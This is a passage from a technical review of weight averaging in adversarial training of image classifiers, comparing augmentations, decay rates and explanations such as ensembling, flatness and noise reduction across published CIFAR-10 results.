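Testing this idea on CIFAR-10 alone required a way to reduce robust overfitting without extra images. One candidate was data augmentation, which alters the training images at random. Rice and colleagues had found that mixup and Cutout slow the decline in robust accuracy without raising its peak, so they seemed to add nothing to early stopping. But if averaging needs a long series of equally robust snapshots, a method that only prevents the decline could still help when combined with it.

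Rebuffi and colleagues compared four augmentations: mixup, which blends images; Cutout, which masks part of an image; padding and cropping; and CutMix. Padding and cropping, the usual choice, shifts the image slightly by adding four pixels on each side and cutting out a random 32 by 32 square. CutMix replaces a patch with the corresponding part of another image and mixes the labels to match. They applied each augmentation before the attack because pasting or blending afterwards would destroy much of the perturbation.

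Without averaging, the results agreed with those of Rice and colleagues. Robust accuracy peaked at roughly the same level with Cutout, CutMix, and padding and cropping, and at a lower level with mixup. After the learning-rate drop, it fell with Cutout and with padding and cropping, but stayed level with mixup and CutMix.

Averaging changed the ranking of the four augmentations. With mixup, the averaged model's robust accuracy dipped just after the drop, when the average combined very different weights, and then rose until the end of training. It finished about a point above the best result for padding and cropping, even though mixup's running model was weaker. CutMix did best of the four, reaching 57.50% against the combined attacks with averaging, compared with 54.44% for padding and cropping.

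In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of the same work, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained ten networks with CutMix and ten with padding and cropping. The scores varied by ±0.24 and ±0.39 points respectively, so chance cannot explain a difference of 3.06 points.

The table shows the gains from averaging. The gain for padding and cropping comes from the published paper, and the other three come from the earlier version. All four are for a WRN-28-10 with a decay rate of 0.999.

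| Augmentation | Running model after the learning-rate drop | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Padding and cropping | Loses robust accuracy | 0.78 points |
| Cutout | Loses robust accuracy | 2.05 points |
| CutMix, fixed patch size | Stays level | 3.14 points |
| Mixup | Stays level | Up to 5.79 points |

The order fits the hypothesis, but the mixup figure is a maximum over several settings, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. The gain for the usual form of CutMix, in which the patch size varies at random, may also be larger than the table shows. Based on another comparison in the published paper, a single CutMix network seems to have scored only about 52.5% without averaging. That would make the gain about five points and put CutMix slightly behind padding and cropping when neither uses averaging.

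Comparing CutMix with padding and cropping is the most informative, because their running models peaked at similar levels. Mixup's running model was weaker, so it had more room to improve.

Rice and colleagues got a negative result for mixup partly because they didn't use averaging and partly because their setting was too strong for adversarial training. The strength of mixup depends on a parameter $\alpha$. Small values leave most blended images close to one of the originals, and larger values produce more even blends. With averaging, Rebuffi and colleagues obtained 55.61% at $\alpha = 0.1$, 55.27% at 0.5 and 53.75% at 1.4. Rice and colleagues had used 1.4, which is worse than padding and cropping even with averaging.

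Automatic augmentation policies also failed to improve robust accuracy, with or without averaging. AutoAugment and RandAugment apply sequences of operations, such as rotation or contrast changes, that other researchers had tuned for ordinary accuracy. Without averaging, Gowal and colleagues got a robust accuracy of 50.37% with AutoAugment and 47.37% with RandAugment, against 50.80% for the baseline. In the earlier version of the follow-up, every network used averaging, and both policies still did worse than padding and cropping.

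In the published paper, AutoAugment with padding and cropping reached 55.68%, and RandAugment retuned for adversarial training reached 55.46%. Removing three operations that damaged robustness (inverting the colours, reducing the number of colour levels, and inverting only the bright pixels) raised RandAugment to 56.51%. Averaging allowed well-chosen augmentation to improve the results, but it could not compensate for poorly chosen augmentation.

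### Where CutMix helps, and where it does not

Rebuffi and colleagues repeated the comparison of CutMix with padding and cropping on other networks and data sets. They used averaging with both augmentations, so these results show how much CutMix adds to averaging, but not how much averaging adds by itself.

On CIFAR-10, CutMix improved the robust accuracy of all six networks tested. The smallest gain was 1.76 points, for a ResNet-18, whose clean accuracy fell from 83.12% to 80.57%. The four Wide ResNets gained between 2.90 and 3.56 points and became more accurate on clean images. Larger networks seem better able to fit the harder training images that CutMix produces.

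With a WRN-28-10, the gain was 1.75 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.00 on TinyImageNet, but only 0.49 on SVHN. SVHN's photographs of house numbers often contain several digits, so a pasted patch can easily add a digit that makes the label ambiguous.

CutMix was also less useful when the training data already included the 500,000 extra images. Adding it lowered the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 63.05% to 62.06%, but raised that of the much larger WRN-70-16 from 65.88% to 66.56%. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the loss to the smaller network's limited capacity. The result also makes sense if CutMix helps mainly by keeping snapshots equally robust, because the extra images already do that.

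### How long the average should be

Changing the augmentation changes many things, including how varied the training images are and how hard they are to fit. A cleaner test keeps the training fixed and changes only the length of the average. Rebuffi and colleagues ran this test for CutMix and for padding and cropping, with decay rates from 0.9 to 0.999.

With padding and cropping, robust accuracy was highest at a decay rate of 0.9925 and fell at higher rates. With CutMix, it kept rising up to 0.999, the highest rate tested, so the best rate may be even higher. These results fit the hypothesis. A long average includes too many of the worse snapshots if robust accuracy starts to fall early in training, but if accuracy stays level, the additional snapshots are about as good as the others.

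Early stopping does not remove this limit, because a long average still includes weights from before the learning-rate drop for some time afterward. If the model being trained has already become less robust by the time those weights leave the average, the window never contains only good snapshots. A shorter average avoids this problem but combines fewer snapshots.

The best decay rates of the two studies are easier to compare when converted into windows. In this table, an epoch means 50,000 training images, whether or not they come from CIFAR-10.

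| Study and setting | Batch size | Best decay rate | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 only | 128 | 0.9975 | 1.0 epoch |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, padding and cropping | 512 | 0.9925 | 1.4 epochs |
| Gowal and colleagues, extra images | 1,024 | 0.995 | 4.1 epochs |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, CutMix | 512 | 0.999 or higher | At least 10.2 epochs |

The decay rates show no obvious pattern, but the windows do. In the two settings with robust overfitting, the best window was little more than one epoch, even though the losses, batch sizes and training lengths differed. With extra images or CutMix, it was several times longer. The exact values are uncertain, since nearby rates often gave similar results. In the first setting, a window of 2.6 epochs was 0.10 points worse than the best.

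Averaging over too long a window can still lower robust accuracy even when overfitting is prevented. In the experiment with extra images, Gowal and colleagues saw robust accuracy fall when the window grew beyond 4.1 epochs. Rebuffi and colleagues used a decay rate of 0.995 when training with extra images, which gives a shorter average than the 0.999 they used for CIFAR-10 alone.

The scores of 57.50% for CutMix and 54.44% for padding and cropping both come from a decay rate of 0.999. In the decay-rate test, this rate suits CutMix but is too high for padding and cropping, so the 3.06-point difference would be somewhat smaller if each augmentation used its own best rate. The 0.78-point gain from averaging with padding and cropping also understates what averaging can do for that augmentation.

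### The largest gain came without any augmentation

Rebuffi and colleagues also report, in a chart caption, that averaging raised the network's robust accuracy from 42.27% to 49.74% when training used no augmentation, not even cropping. This gain of 7.47 points is nearly ten times the gain with padding and cropping, and larger than the gains with mixup, Cutout or CutMix.

The hypothesis that averaging helps most where overfitting is mildest seems to predict the opposite, that the network trained without augmentation should have gained the least. That network sees the same 50,000 images unchanged in each of 400 epochs, so it should overfit more than any of the others, though the published training curves cover only the augmented runs.

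The figure for padding and cropping is somewhat doubtful. The caption gives 53.66% as the score without averaging, but the legend of another chart gives the same number as the score after averaging for mixup at $\alpha = 0$, which means no mixing. One of the two labels is probably wrong, but the error is very unlikely to change the conclusion. For padding and cropping to gain as much as the unaugmented network did, its score without averaging would have to be about 47%, far below the scores of the other running models.

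Training with extra images removed robust overfitting, yet Gowal and colleagues measured a gain from averaging of 0.73 points in that setting, about half the gain on CIFAR-10 alone. The two settings also differed in batch size and number of steps, and the network trained with extra images was more robust and may have had less room to improve, so this is weaker counterevidence than the result without augmentation.

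One way to reconcile these results is to separate robust overfitting from changes in robustness within the averaging window, which the hypothesis treats as nearly the same. Robust overfitting is a decline over tens of epochs, but an average needs equally robust snapshots only within its own window. A run that overfits badly after the learning-rate drop may have a long stable period before it, while the learning rate is still high. Single snapshots from that period are poor, and averaging can help most there, as it did when Izmailov and colleagues kept the learning rate constant in ordinary training. The quick early rise that Gowal and colleagues observed also supports this explanation.

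The unaugmented network may have gained so much because its best average came from before the drop. A training curve for that network, with the chosen checkpoint marked, would be enough to check this guess.

The claim that averaging helps most when overfitting is reduced is too broad. It describes the four augmented settings reasonably well, and the decay-rate test gives good evidence for a narrower version, that a longer average becomes useful when robust accuracy stays level. But the gain from averaging also depends on how poor the single snapshots are. A network with weak snapshots can gain many points from averaging and still end up far behind, as the unaugmented one did, at 49.74% against 57.50% for CutMix.

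## Why averaging improves robustness

Researchers usually explain the gains from weight averaging in one of three ways. The averaged model may act like an ensemble of its snapshots. It may lie in a flatter region of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely raise it. Or averaging may cancel noise in the optimiser's updates, much as a lower learning rate does. All three can be true at once, because the first concerns the network's outputs, the second the loss around its weights, and the third how training reached those weights.

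### The averaged model as an ensemble

A Taylor expansion shows why a network with averaged weights gives nearly the same outputs as an ensemble of its snapshots when they are close together. Suppose that snapshot $\theta_i$ has coefficient $a_i$ in the average, that the coefficients add up to 1, and that $d_i = \theta_i - \theta'$ is the snapshot's offset from the averaged weights $\theta'$. For any one logit $f$,

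$$f_{\theta_i}(x) = f_{\theta'}(x) + g^\top d_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_i^\top H d_i + \dots$$

Here $g$ and $H$ contain the first and second derivatives of the logit with respect to the weights, taken at $\theta'$. Now multiply each equation by its $a_i$ and add them all up. Because $\theta'$ is the average, the offsets cancel ($\sum_i a_i d_i = 0$) and the first-order term disappears:

$$\sum_i a_i f_{\theta_i}(x) - f_{\theta'}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i\, d_i^\top H d_i + \dots$$

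The snapshots' outputs differ from each other roughly in proportion to the offsets, but the ensemble's output differs from the averaged model's only in proportion to the squares of the offsets. For example, take a network with a single weight $w$ and output $w^2$. Snapshots at 0.9 and 1.1 give outputs of 0.81 and 1.21, which differ by 0.40. The ensemble's output is their mean, 1.01, while the averaged weight gives 1, a difference of 0.01. With snapshots half as far apart, the differences are 0.20 and 0.0025.

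Izmailov and colleagues made this argument for SWA in ordinary training. It also applies to an EMA, which changes only the coefficients, and to perturbed images, since $x$ can be any input.

The ensemble has two advantages over its members under attack. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so the loss of the mean logits is never higher than the mean of the snapshots' losses. The attacker must also choose one perturbation for the whole ensemble, and the worst perturbation for one snapshot may not be the worst for another. Each inequality below expresses one of these advantages:

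$$\max_\delta L\Big(\sum_i a_i f_{\theta_i}(x+\delta),y\Big) \;\le\; \max_\delta \sum_i a_i L\big(f_{\theta_i}(x+\delta),y\big) \;\le\; \sum_i a_i \max_\delta L\big(f_{\theta_i}(x+\delta),y\big)$$

The ensemble's robust loss (its loss under the worst allowed perturbation) is therefore never higher than the average robust loss of its members. It can still be higher than the best member's, so adding snapshots that are much worse than the best can do harm. This fits the finding that including too many overfitted snapshots in an average lowers its robust accuracy. The inequality does not extend to accuracy, however, because a model can have a lower average loss and still make more mistakes.

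### Linear in the image, linear in the weights

Rebuffi and colleagues justify the step from ensembles to weight averaging differently. They argue that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear, and that averaging weights is equivalent to ensembling if the network is linear. But robust networks are locally linear in the image, meaning that their outputs change roughly in proportion to the perturbation within the perturbation limit. The equivalence requires linearity in the weights, which does not follow from linearity in the image.

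Averaging the weights of two networks can give a different result from averaging their outputs, even when both networks are linear in their input. For example, a network with two weights and output $w_2 w_1 x$ outputs $x$ when both weights are 1 and also when both are −1, so an ensemble of these two networks outputs $x$. Averaging their weights sets both weights to 0, and the resulting network outputs 0 for every input.

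Linearity in the image gives some linearity in the first layer's weights, because a change in those weights can have the same effect as a change in the image. This argument does not cover the later layers, or changes in several layers that multiply each other, as in the example.

The argument for ensembling is stronger if it doesn't rely on robust networks being linear. It only requires the snapshots to be close enough that the second-order term is small, which is plausible for snapshots from one stretch of a single run. The approximation can fail when the weights change a lot, which would explain why the averaged model's accuracy dips briefly just after the learning-rate drop.

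### Evidence from pairs and snapshots

Rebuffi and colleagues tested whether ensembling helps against attacks by training WRN-28-10 networks separately on CIFAR-10, stopping each one early, and averaging the predictions of two at a time. With padding and cropping, the pair reached 55.69% robust accuracy, compared with 54.44% for a single network. With CutMix, the pair reached 56.35%, a reported 3.82 points above a single network.

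The 54.44% is probably the wrong baseline, because it is also the score with weight averaging, and the score without it is 53.66%. The networks in the CutMix pair cannot have used averaging, since their implied baseline is only about 52.5%. For the padding-and-cropping pair, ensembling improved the score by about 2.0 points if the networks did not use weight averaging, or by 1.25 points on top of weight averaging if they did.

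A single averaged network also beat the pair with CutMix, 57.50% to 56.35%, but lost to it with padding and cropping, 54.44% to 55.69%. The ensembling explanation fits both results if the averaged model combines many good snapshots in a CutMix run but includes overfitted ones in a run with padding and cropping.

Still, the pairs only show that ensembling improves robustness. If weight averaging works for the same reason, snapshots from a single run must also make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues took three snapshots from a CutMix run without weight averaging, all with about the same robust accuracy. Of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot failed on an average of 888 that the other two classified correctly under attack. If each snapshot failed on about 47% of the images, nearly a fifth of its errors were on images that both of the others got right.

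That is a lot of disagreement, but it does not show how much an ensemble would gain. If exactly one snapshot fails on $n_1$ images and exactly two fail on $n_2$, a majority vote among the three makes $(n_1 - n_2)/3$ fewer errors than the average snapshot. The reported figure gives $n_1 = 3 \times 888 = 2{,}664$, but there is no figure for $n_2$, and if it were just as large, the vote would gain nothing. The errors also come from separate attacks on each snapshot, whereas an attacker facing the ensemble would have to use one perturbation for all three.

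Rebuffi and colleagues conclude that CutMix helps because its snapshots are diverse and equally robust. They did not publish the same count for padding and cropping, so their evidence is stronger for equal robustness than for diversity.

### Flat minima

The idea that flat minima generalise better comes from ordinary training. The loss on new images differs slightly in shape from the loss on the training images, so their minima lie at slightly different weights. In a flat region, this mismatch adds little to the loss on new images. If the loss near the minimum is $\tfrac{1}{2}c\,w^2$, where $c$ is the curvature, and the minimum for new images is 0.1 away, the extra loss is 0.005 for $c = 1$ and 0.05 for $c = 10$.

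During training, SGD moves back and forth across a valley in the loss, and the average of its positions lies nearer the middle. Chen and colleagues argued from plots of the loss surface that averaging leads to a flatter region in adversarial training too, but the middle of a valley is not necessarily flatter than its sides. In the quadratic example, the curvature is $c$ everywhere, so averaging lowers the loss without changing the flatness.

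Averaging can find a flatter region of the loss only if the curvature varies. Morales-Brotons and colleagues cite one proposal that valleys in the loss are often steep on one side and gentle on the other. SGD tends to end up near the steep side, and averaging moves the weights towards the gentle one.

Measuring flatness is difficult because a network's weights can change greatly without changing its predictions. In a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output the same. A perturbation of fixed size is then 10 times smaller relative to the first layer's weights and 10 times larger relative to the second's, so a simple flatness measure gives different values for the same function. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) gives this as a reason to distrust traditional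 measures and proposes a new measure that such rescaling does not affect.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, applied the same principle to adversarial training. Their main measure is the average increase in robust loss when a random perturbation $\nu$ changes the weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_{\theta+\nu}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

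A lower value means a flatter region. In each layer, the norm of the perturbation is at most half the norm of the weights. The attack restarts for each perturbed network. A second measure uses the worst weight perturbation found instead of an average over random ones, and limits perturbations to a much smaller size.

To check the measures, they halved and doubled the convolutional weights of a ResNet-18, where batch normalisation cancels the effect of rescaling. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a common measure of curvature, was 1,990 for the original network, 7,936 with halved weights and 505 with doubled weights. Their average measure changed much less, from 1.21 for the original network to 1.36 and 1.27 for the rescaled ones. Because the three networks make almost the same predictions, these differences also show how much the measure varies at random.

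### A strong correlation with several possible causes

Stutz and colleagues trained more than 70 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without early stopping. They compared plain adversarial training with TRADES, MART, extra unlabelled images, label smoothing, weight averaging and several other methods, and also varied the learning rate, batch size and activation function. Across these networks, robust test loss had a correlation of 0.85 with the average flatness measure and 0.54 with the worst-case measure. Within a single run of plain adversarial training, flatness and robust test loss also worsened together once robust overfitting began.

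Stutz, Hein and Schiele give results for individual networks in *Supplementary Material for Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. The table shows some of their end-of-training results, with error rates converted to accuracies. Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack and robust loss against PGD-20, both on 1,000 test images.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Robust loss | Flatness value (lower is flatter) |
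|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 37.2% | 3.91 | 1.22 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1% | 1.18 | 0.32 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 45.7% | 1.31 | 0.35 |
| Batch size 8 instead of 128 | 41.8% | 2.22 | 1.55 |
| EMA, τ = 0.9975 | 40.0% | 3.88 | 1.29 |
| Label smoothing | 38.8% | 2.12 | 0.65 |
| Constant learning rate of 0.05 | 37.1% | 1.92 | 0.44 |

The network with the constant learning rate was much flatter than the plain one but no more accurate under attack. Training with a batch size of 8 gained 4.6 points even though it ended in a sharper region. Flatness is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for higher robust accuracy, although it goes with lower robust loss in most of these networks.

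Part of the correlation may come from confidence. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of about 2.3, so the plain network's 3.91 means it was confidently wrong on many attacked images. Doubling a network's logits would not change its decisions, but it would raise the loss on confident mistakes and make that loss more sensitive to the weights. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be less confident, has the opposite effect. It nearly halved both the robust loss and the flatness value here, but raised robust accuracy by only 1.6 points.

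Experiments that change flatness on purpose are better evidence than a correlation. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) shifts the weights in a harmful direction before computing each update, so that training favours regions where such shifts do less damage. As Stutz and colleagues increased its strength, the flatness value (lower is flatter) fell from 1.44 to 0.54 and then 0.35, and final robust test accuracy rose from 41.3% to 45.0% and then 45.7%. But AWP also made the training images much harder to fit. Robust accuracy on the training set was 56.9% at the highest strength, against 89.3% for plain training. Less overfitting could therefore explain both the flatter region and the better test result.

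Wang and colleagues provide a theoretical reason to expect flatness to help. They derive an upper bound on the robust test loss, averaged over random weights around $\theta$. Apart from constants and small terms, minimising the bound means minimising

$$\hat R(\theta) + c_1\|\theta\|_2^2 + c_2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla_\theta^2 \hat R(\theta)\big)$$

where $\hat R$ is the robust training loss, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants, and the trace adds up the curvature in all directions. Enlarging the weights to make the curvature look smaller would increase the term with the norm.

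They then trained vision transformers (transformer-based image classifiers) with a penalty on the trace for the last layer. On ImageNet, robust accuracy was 2.7 points higher than with the best existing method they tried. But this trace is the squared size of the network's final features multiplied by a measure of how uncertain its prediction is. The penalty therefore favours small features and confident predictions, and either could contribute to the gain.

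Even if flatness improves robustness, it can explain the benefit of averaging only if averaging leads to flatter regions. Stutz and colleagues list weight averaging among the methods known to improve flatness, but none of their four EMAs was flatter than the plain network on the average-case measure. With decay rates from 0.98 to 0.9975, the EMAs scored between 1.29 and 1.44, compared with 1.22 without averaging (lower is flatter). On the worst-case measure they scored between 4.98 and 6.51, but just retraining the plain network changed its score from 6.49 to 5.1.

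This does not rule out flatness either, because their measurements come from the end of training. By then the learning rate was only 0.00005, and the longest of the four averages had a window of about one epoch, so the averaged models must have been almost identical to the model being trained. The differences in final robust accuracy between the EMAs and the plain network are probably mostly due to variation between runs. With early stopping, the EMA with the highest decay rate reached 47.0% robust accuracy, against 45.4% for the plain network, but the tables do not include the flatness of these earlier checkpoints.

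### Averaging as a substitute for a lower learning rate

At a constant learning rate, the noise in SGD's updates keeps the weights moving around the minimum. A conventional schedule lowers the rate to reduce this movement, but averaging the weights reduces it even at a constant rate.

A model with one weight shows how large the effect can be. Near a minimum with curvature $h$, an update with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by $a = 1 - \eta h$ and adds some noise. An EMA then multiplies the variance of that distance by

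$$\frac{1-\tau}{1+\tau}\cdot\frac{1+a\tau}{1-a\tau}$$

With $\eta h = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.99$, the variance falls to about 9% of its original value. Without averaging, the same reduction would require a learning rate about 11 times lower. In a direction where the curvature is 100 times smaller, the same EMA leaves 91% of the variance. The weight moves so slowly there that all the snapshots in the window are on the same side of the minimum, so only a longer average would help.

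In ordinary image classification, Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that averaging could replace the last phase of learning-rate decay, but that it produced a different network. The difference was clearest on CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 whose human annotators got about 40% of the training labels wrong. The EMA of a ResNet-34 peaked at 65.15% clean accuracy at epoch 100, when the learning rate was still about 0.4. As the rate decreased further, the network memorised the wrong labels, and the EMA's accuracy fell to 55.5%. The best running model was 9.65 points below the EMA's peak.

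Morales-Brotons and colleagues attribute this memorisation to the lower learning rate rather than the longer training. In their view, the noise at a high learning rate stops the network from fitting details specific to the training set, and averaging then removes the noise from the final weights. A low learning rate also removes the noise, but lets the network fit those details.

The EMA also differed from the final running model in other ways. Two WRN-28-10 networks trained separately on CIFAR-100 disagreed on 15.69% of the test images, while the EMAs of two such runs disagreed on 8.88%. With the EMA, the features a ResNet-18 learned on TinyImageNet transferred better to CIFAR-100, where a linear classifier on top of them reached 57.78%, compared with 52.77% without it. These comparisons are between an EMA stopped early and a running model trained to the end, so early stopping may explain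 some of the difference.

All of these experiments used clean images, but the calculation for one weight should also apply to adversarial training because it depends only on the curvature and the noise. It would predict the quick early rise in the averaged model's robust accuracy that Gowal and colleagues saw at the highest learning rate.

The account of memorisation applies less well to robust overfitting. It fits the fact that robust overfitting often starts soon after a drop in the learning rate, but Stutz and colleagues also found robust overfitting with constant learning rates. Between the early-stopping checkpoint and the end of training, robust accuracy fell from 39.0% to 32.6% at a constant rate of 0.01, and from 41.1% to 37.1% at 0.05. Longer training can therefore cause robust overfitting even when the learning rate stays high.

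Their results with small batches, which make the updates noisier, fit the account better. With a batch size of 8, robust accuracy was 41.8% both at the early-stopping checkpoint and at the end, so the decline disappeared. However, the plain network's best checkpoint reached 45.4%. The extra noise seems to have prevented overfitting but made the snapshots less accurate. Averaging might recover the lost accuracy, but Stutz and colleagues did not combine it with small batches.

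### Where the explanations disagree

When snapshots are close together, ensembling and noise reduction are hard to tell apart as explanations. Averaging the weights cancels the differences between the snapshots, and the Taylor expansion shows that this has nearly the same effect as averaging their outputs. In the noise-reduction explanation, those differences are errors around one good set of weights, while in the ensembling explanation, the snapshots are different classifiers that correct each other's mistakes.

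A sharp cut in the learning rate could distinguish the two explanations. If averaging only removes noise, lowering the rate to almost zero over a few epochs should produce an equally robust network, but if averaging works by combining different classifiers, the averaged model should still be more robust. Gowal and colleagues came close to running this test. Their unaveraged model peaked shortly after its learning rate had fallen to a hundredth of the starting value, and the best averaged models were still about 1.4 points more robust. This is only moderate evidence that noise reduction isn't the whole explanation, because some noise remained and the averaged model's longer peak made it easier to choose a good checkpoint. A cleaner experiment would start both models from the same snapshot before the drop and compare them over the same few epochs.

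Comparing the averaged model with an ensemble of the same snapshots would help show whether averaging improves robustness through ensembling or through flatness. The two should be about equally robust if averaging works by ensembling, but the averaged model should be more robust if it benefits from lying in a flatter region than the snapshots do. Izmailov and colleagues found that the two made nearly the same predictions in ordinary training. Rebuffi and colleagues did not report this comparison for adversarial training, where it would require attacking the ensemble as a whole.

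If flatness is the main reason averaging helps, averaging should also add little to a method that already leads to flat regions. Gowal and colleagues found a smaller gain from averaging with extra images than without them, and Stutz and colleagues found that training with such images produced one of the flatter networks in their study. But the settings with and without extra images also differed in other ways. CutMix may be a counterexample, since it prevents robust overfitting and averaging still adds three points or more. That depends on whether CutMix alone leads to a flat region, which neither Rebuffi and colleagues nor Stutz and colleagues measured.

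## Averages that filter, reweight or feed back into training

Once the model being trained begins to overfit, a plain average of its weights includes the less robust ones too. Between 2022 and 2025, several groups tried to exclude those weights or to use the average to steer training away from them. They mostly report large gains over ordinary adversarial training, but a plain average already provides part of that gain, so it is the more useful baseline.

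### A smoother learning-rate schedule

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Self-Ensemble Adversarial Training for Improved Robustness*, introduced a method called SEAT. It is an EMA whose decay rate at step $t$ is

$$\tau_t=\min\Big(\tau,\ \frac{t}{t+c}\Big)$$

The constant $c$ sets the length of this warm-up, which is much like the one Morales-Brotons and colleagues later used. Wang and Wang tried values of $c$ up to 10,000 and found that large values did slightly worse.

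Up to this point SEAT is an ordinary EMA, and its main change is to the learning rate. For a ResNet-18, Wang and Wang keep the rate at 0.01 for 40 epochs, then lower it linearly to 0.001 at epoch 60 and linearly again to 0.0001 at epoch 120, instead of making the usual sudden cuts.

Wang and Wang chose this schedule after measuring how much the snapshots differ. At each epoch they compared the network's outputs with those of recent snapshots and recorded the smallest difference, averaged over the data. The difference shrank during training and fell further after each sudden cut in the learning rate. They call this homogenisation, and averaging nearly identical snapshots changes little.

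Homogenisation explains why the average stops helping, but the average loses robustness only if the running model has also overfitted. Because the snapshots are so similar, the average is almost identical to the running model and has the same weakness. If the snapshots were all alike and all robust, their average would be robust too.

The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
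|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 84.32% | 48.29% | 44.37% |
| EMA, sudden cuts | 80.91% | 54.58% | 45.85% |
| EMA, learning-rate warm-up | 82.74% | 55.31% | 45.82% |
| EMA, cosine schedule | 83.00% | 55.09% | 50.48% |
| EMA, straight-line schedule (SEAT) | 83.70% | 56.02% | 51.30% |
| EMA, cyclical schedule | 83.14% | 56.03% | 51.44% |

Replacing the sudden cuts with straight lines raised the ResNet-18's accuracy against AutoAttack by 5.45 points. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.19 and 0.26 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The same change raised a WRN-32-10's accuracy against AutoAttack from 49.96% to 55.67%. Under PGD-20, a weaker test, the ResNet-18 gained only 1.4 points, so testing with PGD-20 alone would have hidden most of the effect.

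The AutoAttack figures are inconsistent. Accuracy against the full set of attacks can't be higher than accuracy against any one of them, but Wang and Wang report 51.30% for SEAT against the full set and 50.88% against one of its components. For the EMA with sudden cuts, the figures are 45.85% and 45.11%. Errors of this size are too small to explain the five-point gain, but they make the smaller differences in the paper unreliable.

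It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from averaging, because the straight-line schedule could have made the individual snapshots more robust as well as more varied. Wang and Wang plot the running model's accuracy against PGD-20 under each schedule, but their AutoAttack tables omit the running model under this one. The straight-line schedule also does not suit every loss. SEAT combined with TRADES scored 49.91%, below SEAT alone, and Wang and Wang suggest that TRADES produces worse snapshots when the learning rate does not fall in sudden cuts.

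The averaging adds almost no training time. With SEAT, training took 273 minutes for the ResNet-18 and 1,544 minutes for the WRN-32-10, compared with 272 and 1,534 minutes without it.

### Averaged weights against averaged predictions

Wang and Wang also argue that averaging weights works better than averaging predictions. In one test, they combined the outputs of four networks trained with different methods and got 46.17% against AutoAttack. One of the four scored only 31.25% alone, which probably hurt the result. A second ensemble, of five TRADES networks with different values of $\beta$, scored 49.2%, a point more than a single TRADES network and about two points less than SEAT.

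SEAT looks like the more practical defence, because the second ensemble requires five training runs and five forward passes per image. But the experiment does not show that averaging weights is better in itself, because the ensembles combined separately trained networks rather than SEAT's own snapshots. Both the networks and the method of combining them differed.

Their theoretical argument has a similar gap. They start from the Taylor expansion that links averaged weights to an ensemble, but give the ensemble different coefficients from the EMA's. They conclude that SEAT's predictions differ from the ensemble's and so avoid the homogenisation that spoils the ensemble's predictions. But the ensemble could use the EMA's coefficients, and then the two would nearly coincide. Even where they differ, the theorem gives no reason to expect the averaged weights to be more robust.

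### A median instead of a mean

Hu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *MEAT*, borrow an idea from signal processing. A mean filter smears a sudden spike over the neighbouring values, while a median filter removes it. They regard the extreme weights of overfitted snapshots as spikes of this kind. In a 120-epoch run they collect snapshots from epoch 60 onward and set each weight $j$ of the final network separately:

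$$\theta'_j=\mathrm{median}\big(\theta_{1,j},\theta_{2,j},\dots,\theta_{n,j}\big)$$

If a weight has the values 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.60 in five snapshots, the outlier pulls the mean up to 0.208, while the median is 0.11. After taking the median, Hu and colleagues recompute the batch-normalisation statistics, as in SWA.

The median has this advantage only when bad values are rare. If the weight instead drifts steadily from 0.10 to 0.50, the mean and the median are both 0.30. Robust overfitting goes on for tens of epochs, so a drift seems at least as likely as isolated spikes. Hu and colleagues support their account with a histogram in which the weights of the last convolutional layer are less spread out after the median is applied. The histogram shows that the median removed extreme values, but not that those values had caused the overfitting.

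The usual argument that averaged weights approximate an ensemble also does not generally apply to the median. It relies on the snapshots' offsets from the average cancelling, which removes the first-order term in the Taylor expansion, and offsets from a median do not usually cancel. The median therefore probably works for some reason other than imitating an ensemble of all the snapshots.

Hu and colleagues tested a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. IDBH in the table is a data augmentation method that controls how difficult the altered images are.

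| Training | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 45.62% | 41.99% |
| Plain weight averaging | 52.79% | 49.88% |
| SEAT | 54.82% | 47.95% |
| MEAT | 55.20% | 54.26% |
| IDBH and plain weight averaging | 55.72% | 55.70% |
| IDBH and MEAT | 56.13% | 55.89% |

The median helps most at the end of training. MEAT lost about one point after its peak, while plain averaging lost nearly three and SEAT almost seven. SEAT's smoother schedule evidently did not prevent the decline in this experiment, so SEAT still needs early stopping.

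At the best checkpoint, MEAT is only 0.38 points ahead of SEAT. Hu and colleagues don't report variation between runs, but Wang and Wang's five SEAT runs on the similar WRN-32-10 had a standard deviation of 0.22 points, so two single runs could easily differ by 0.38. With IDBH, plain averaging loses almost no robustness after its peak, and the median adds 0.41 points at the best checkpoint and 0.19 at the last. On CIFAR-100, MEAT without IDBH still fell from 30.64% to 27.42%, so the median does not always prevent overfitting.

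MEAT beats plain averaging by 2.41 points at the best checkpoint, but this lead is harder to interpret because the paper describes the plain average in two ways. Its formula is an EMA, but the discussion of the results says plain averaging weights every snapshot equally and attributes SEAT's steeper decline to its EMA. An equal-weight average from epoch 60 and an EMA with a short window would behave differently by epoch 120.

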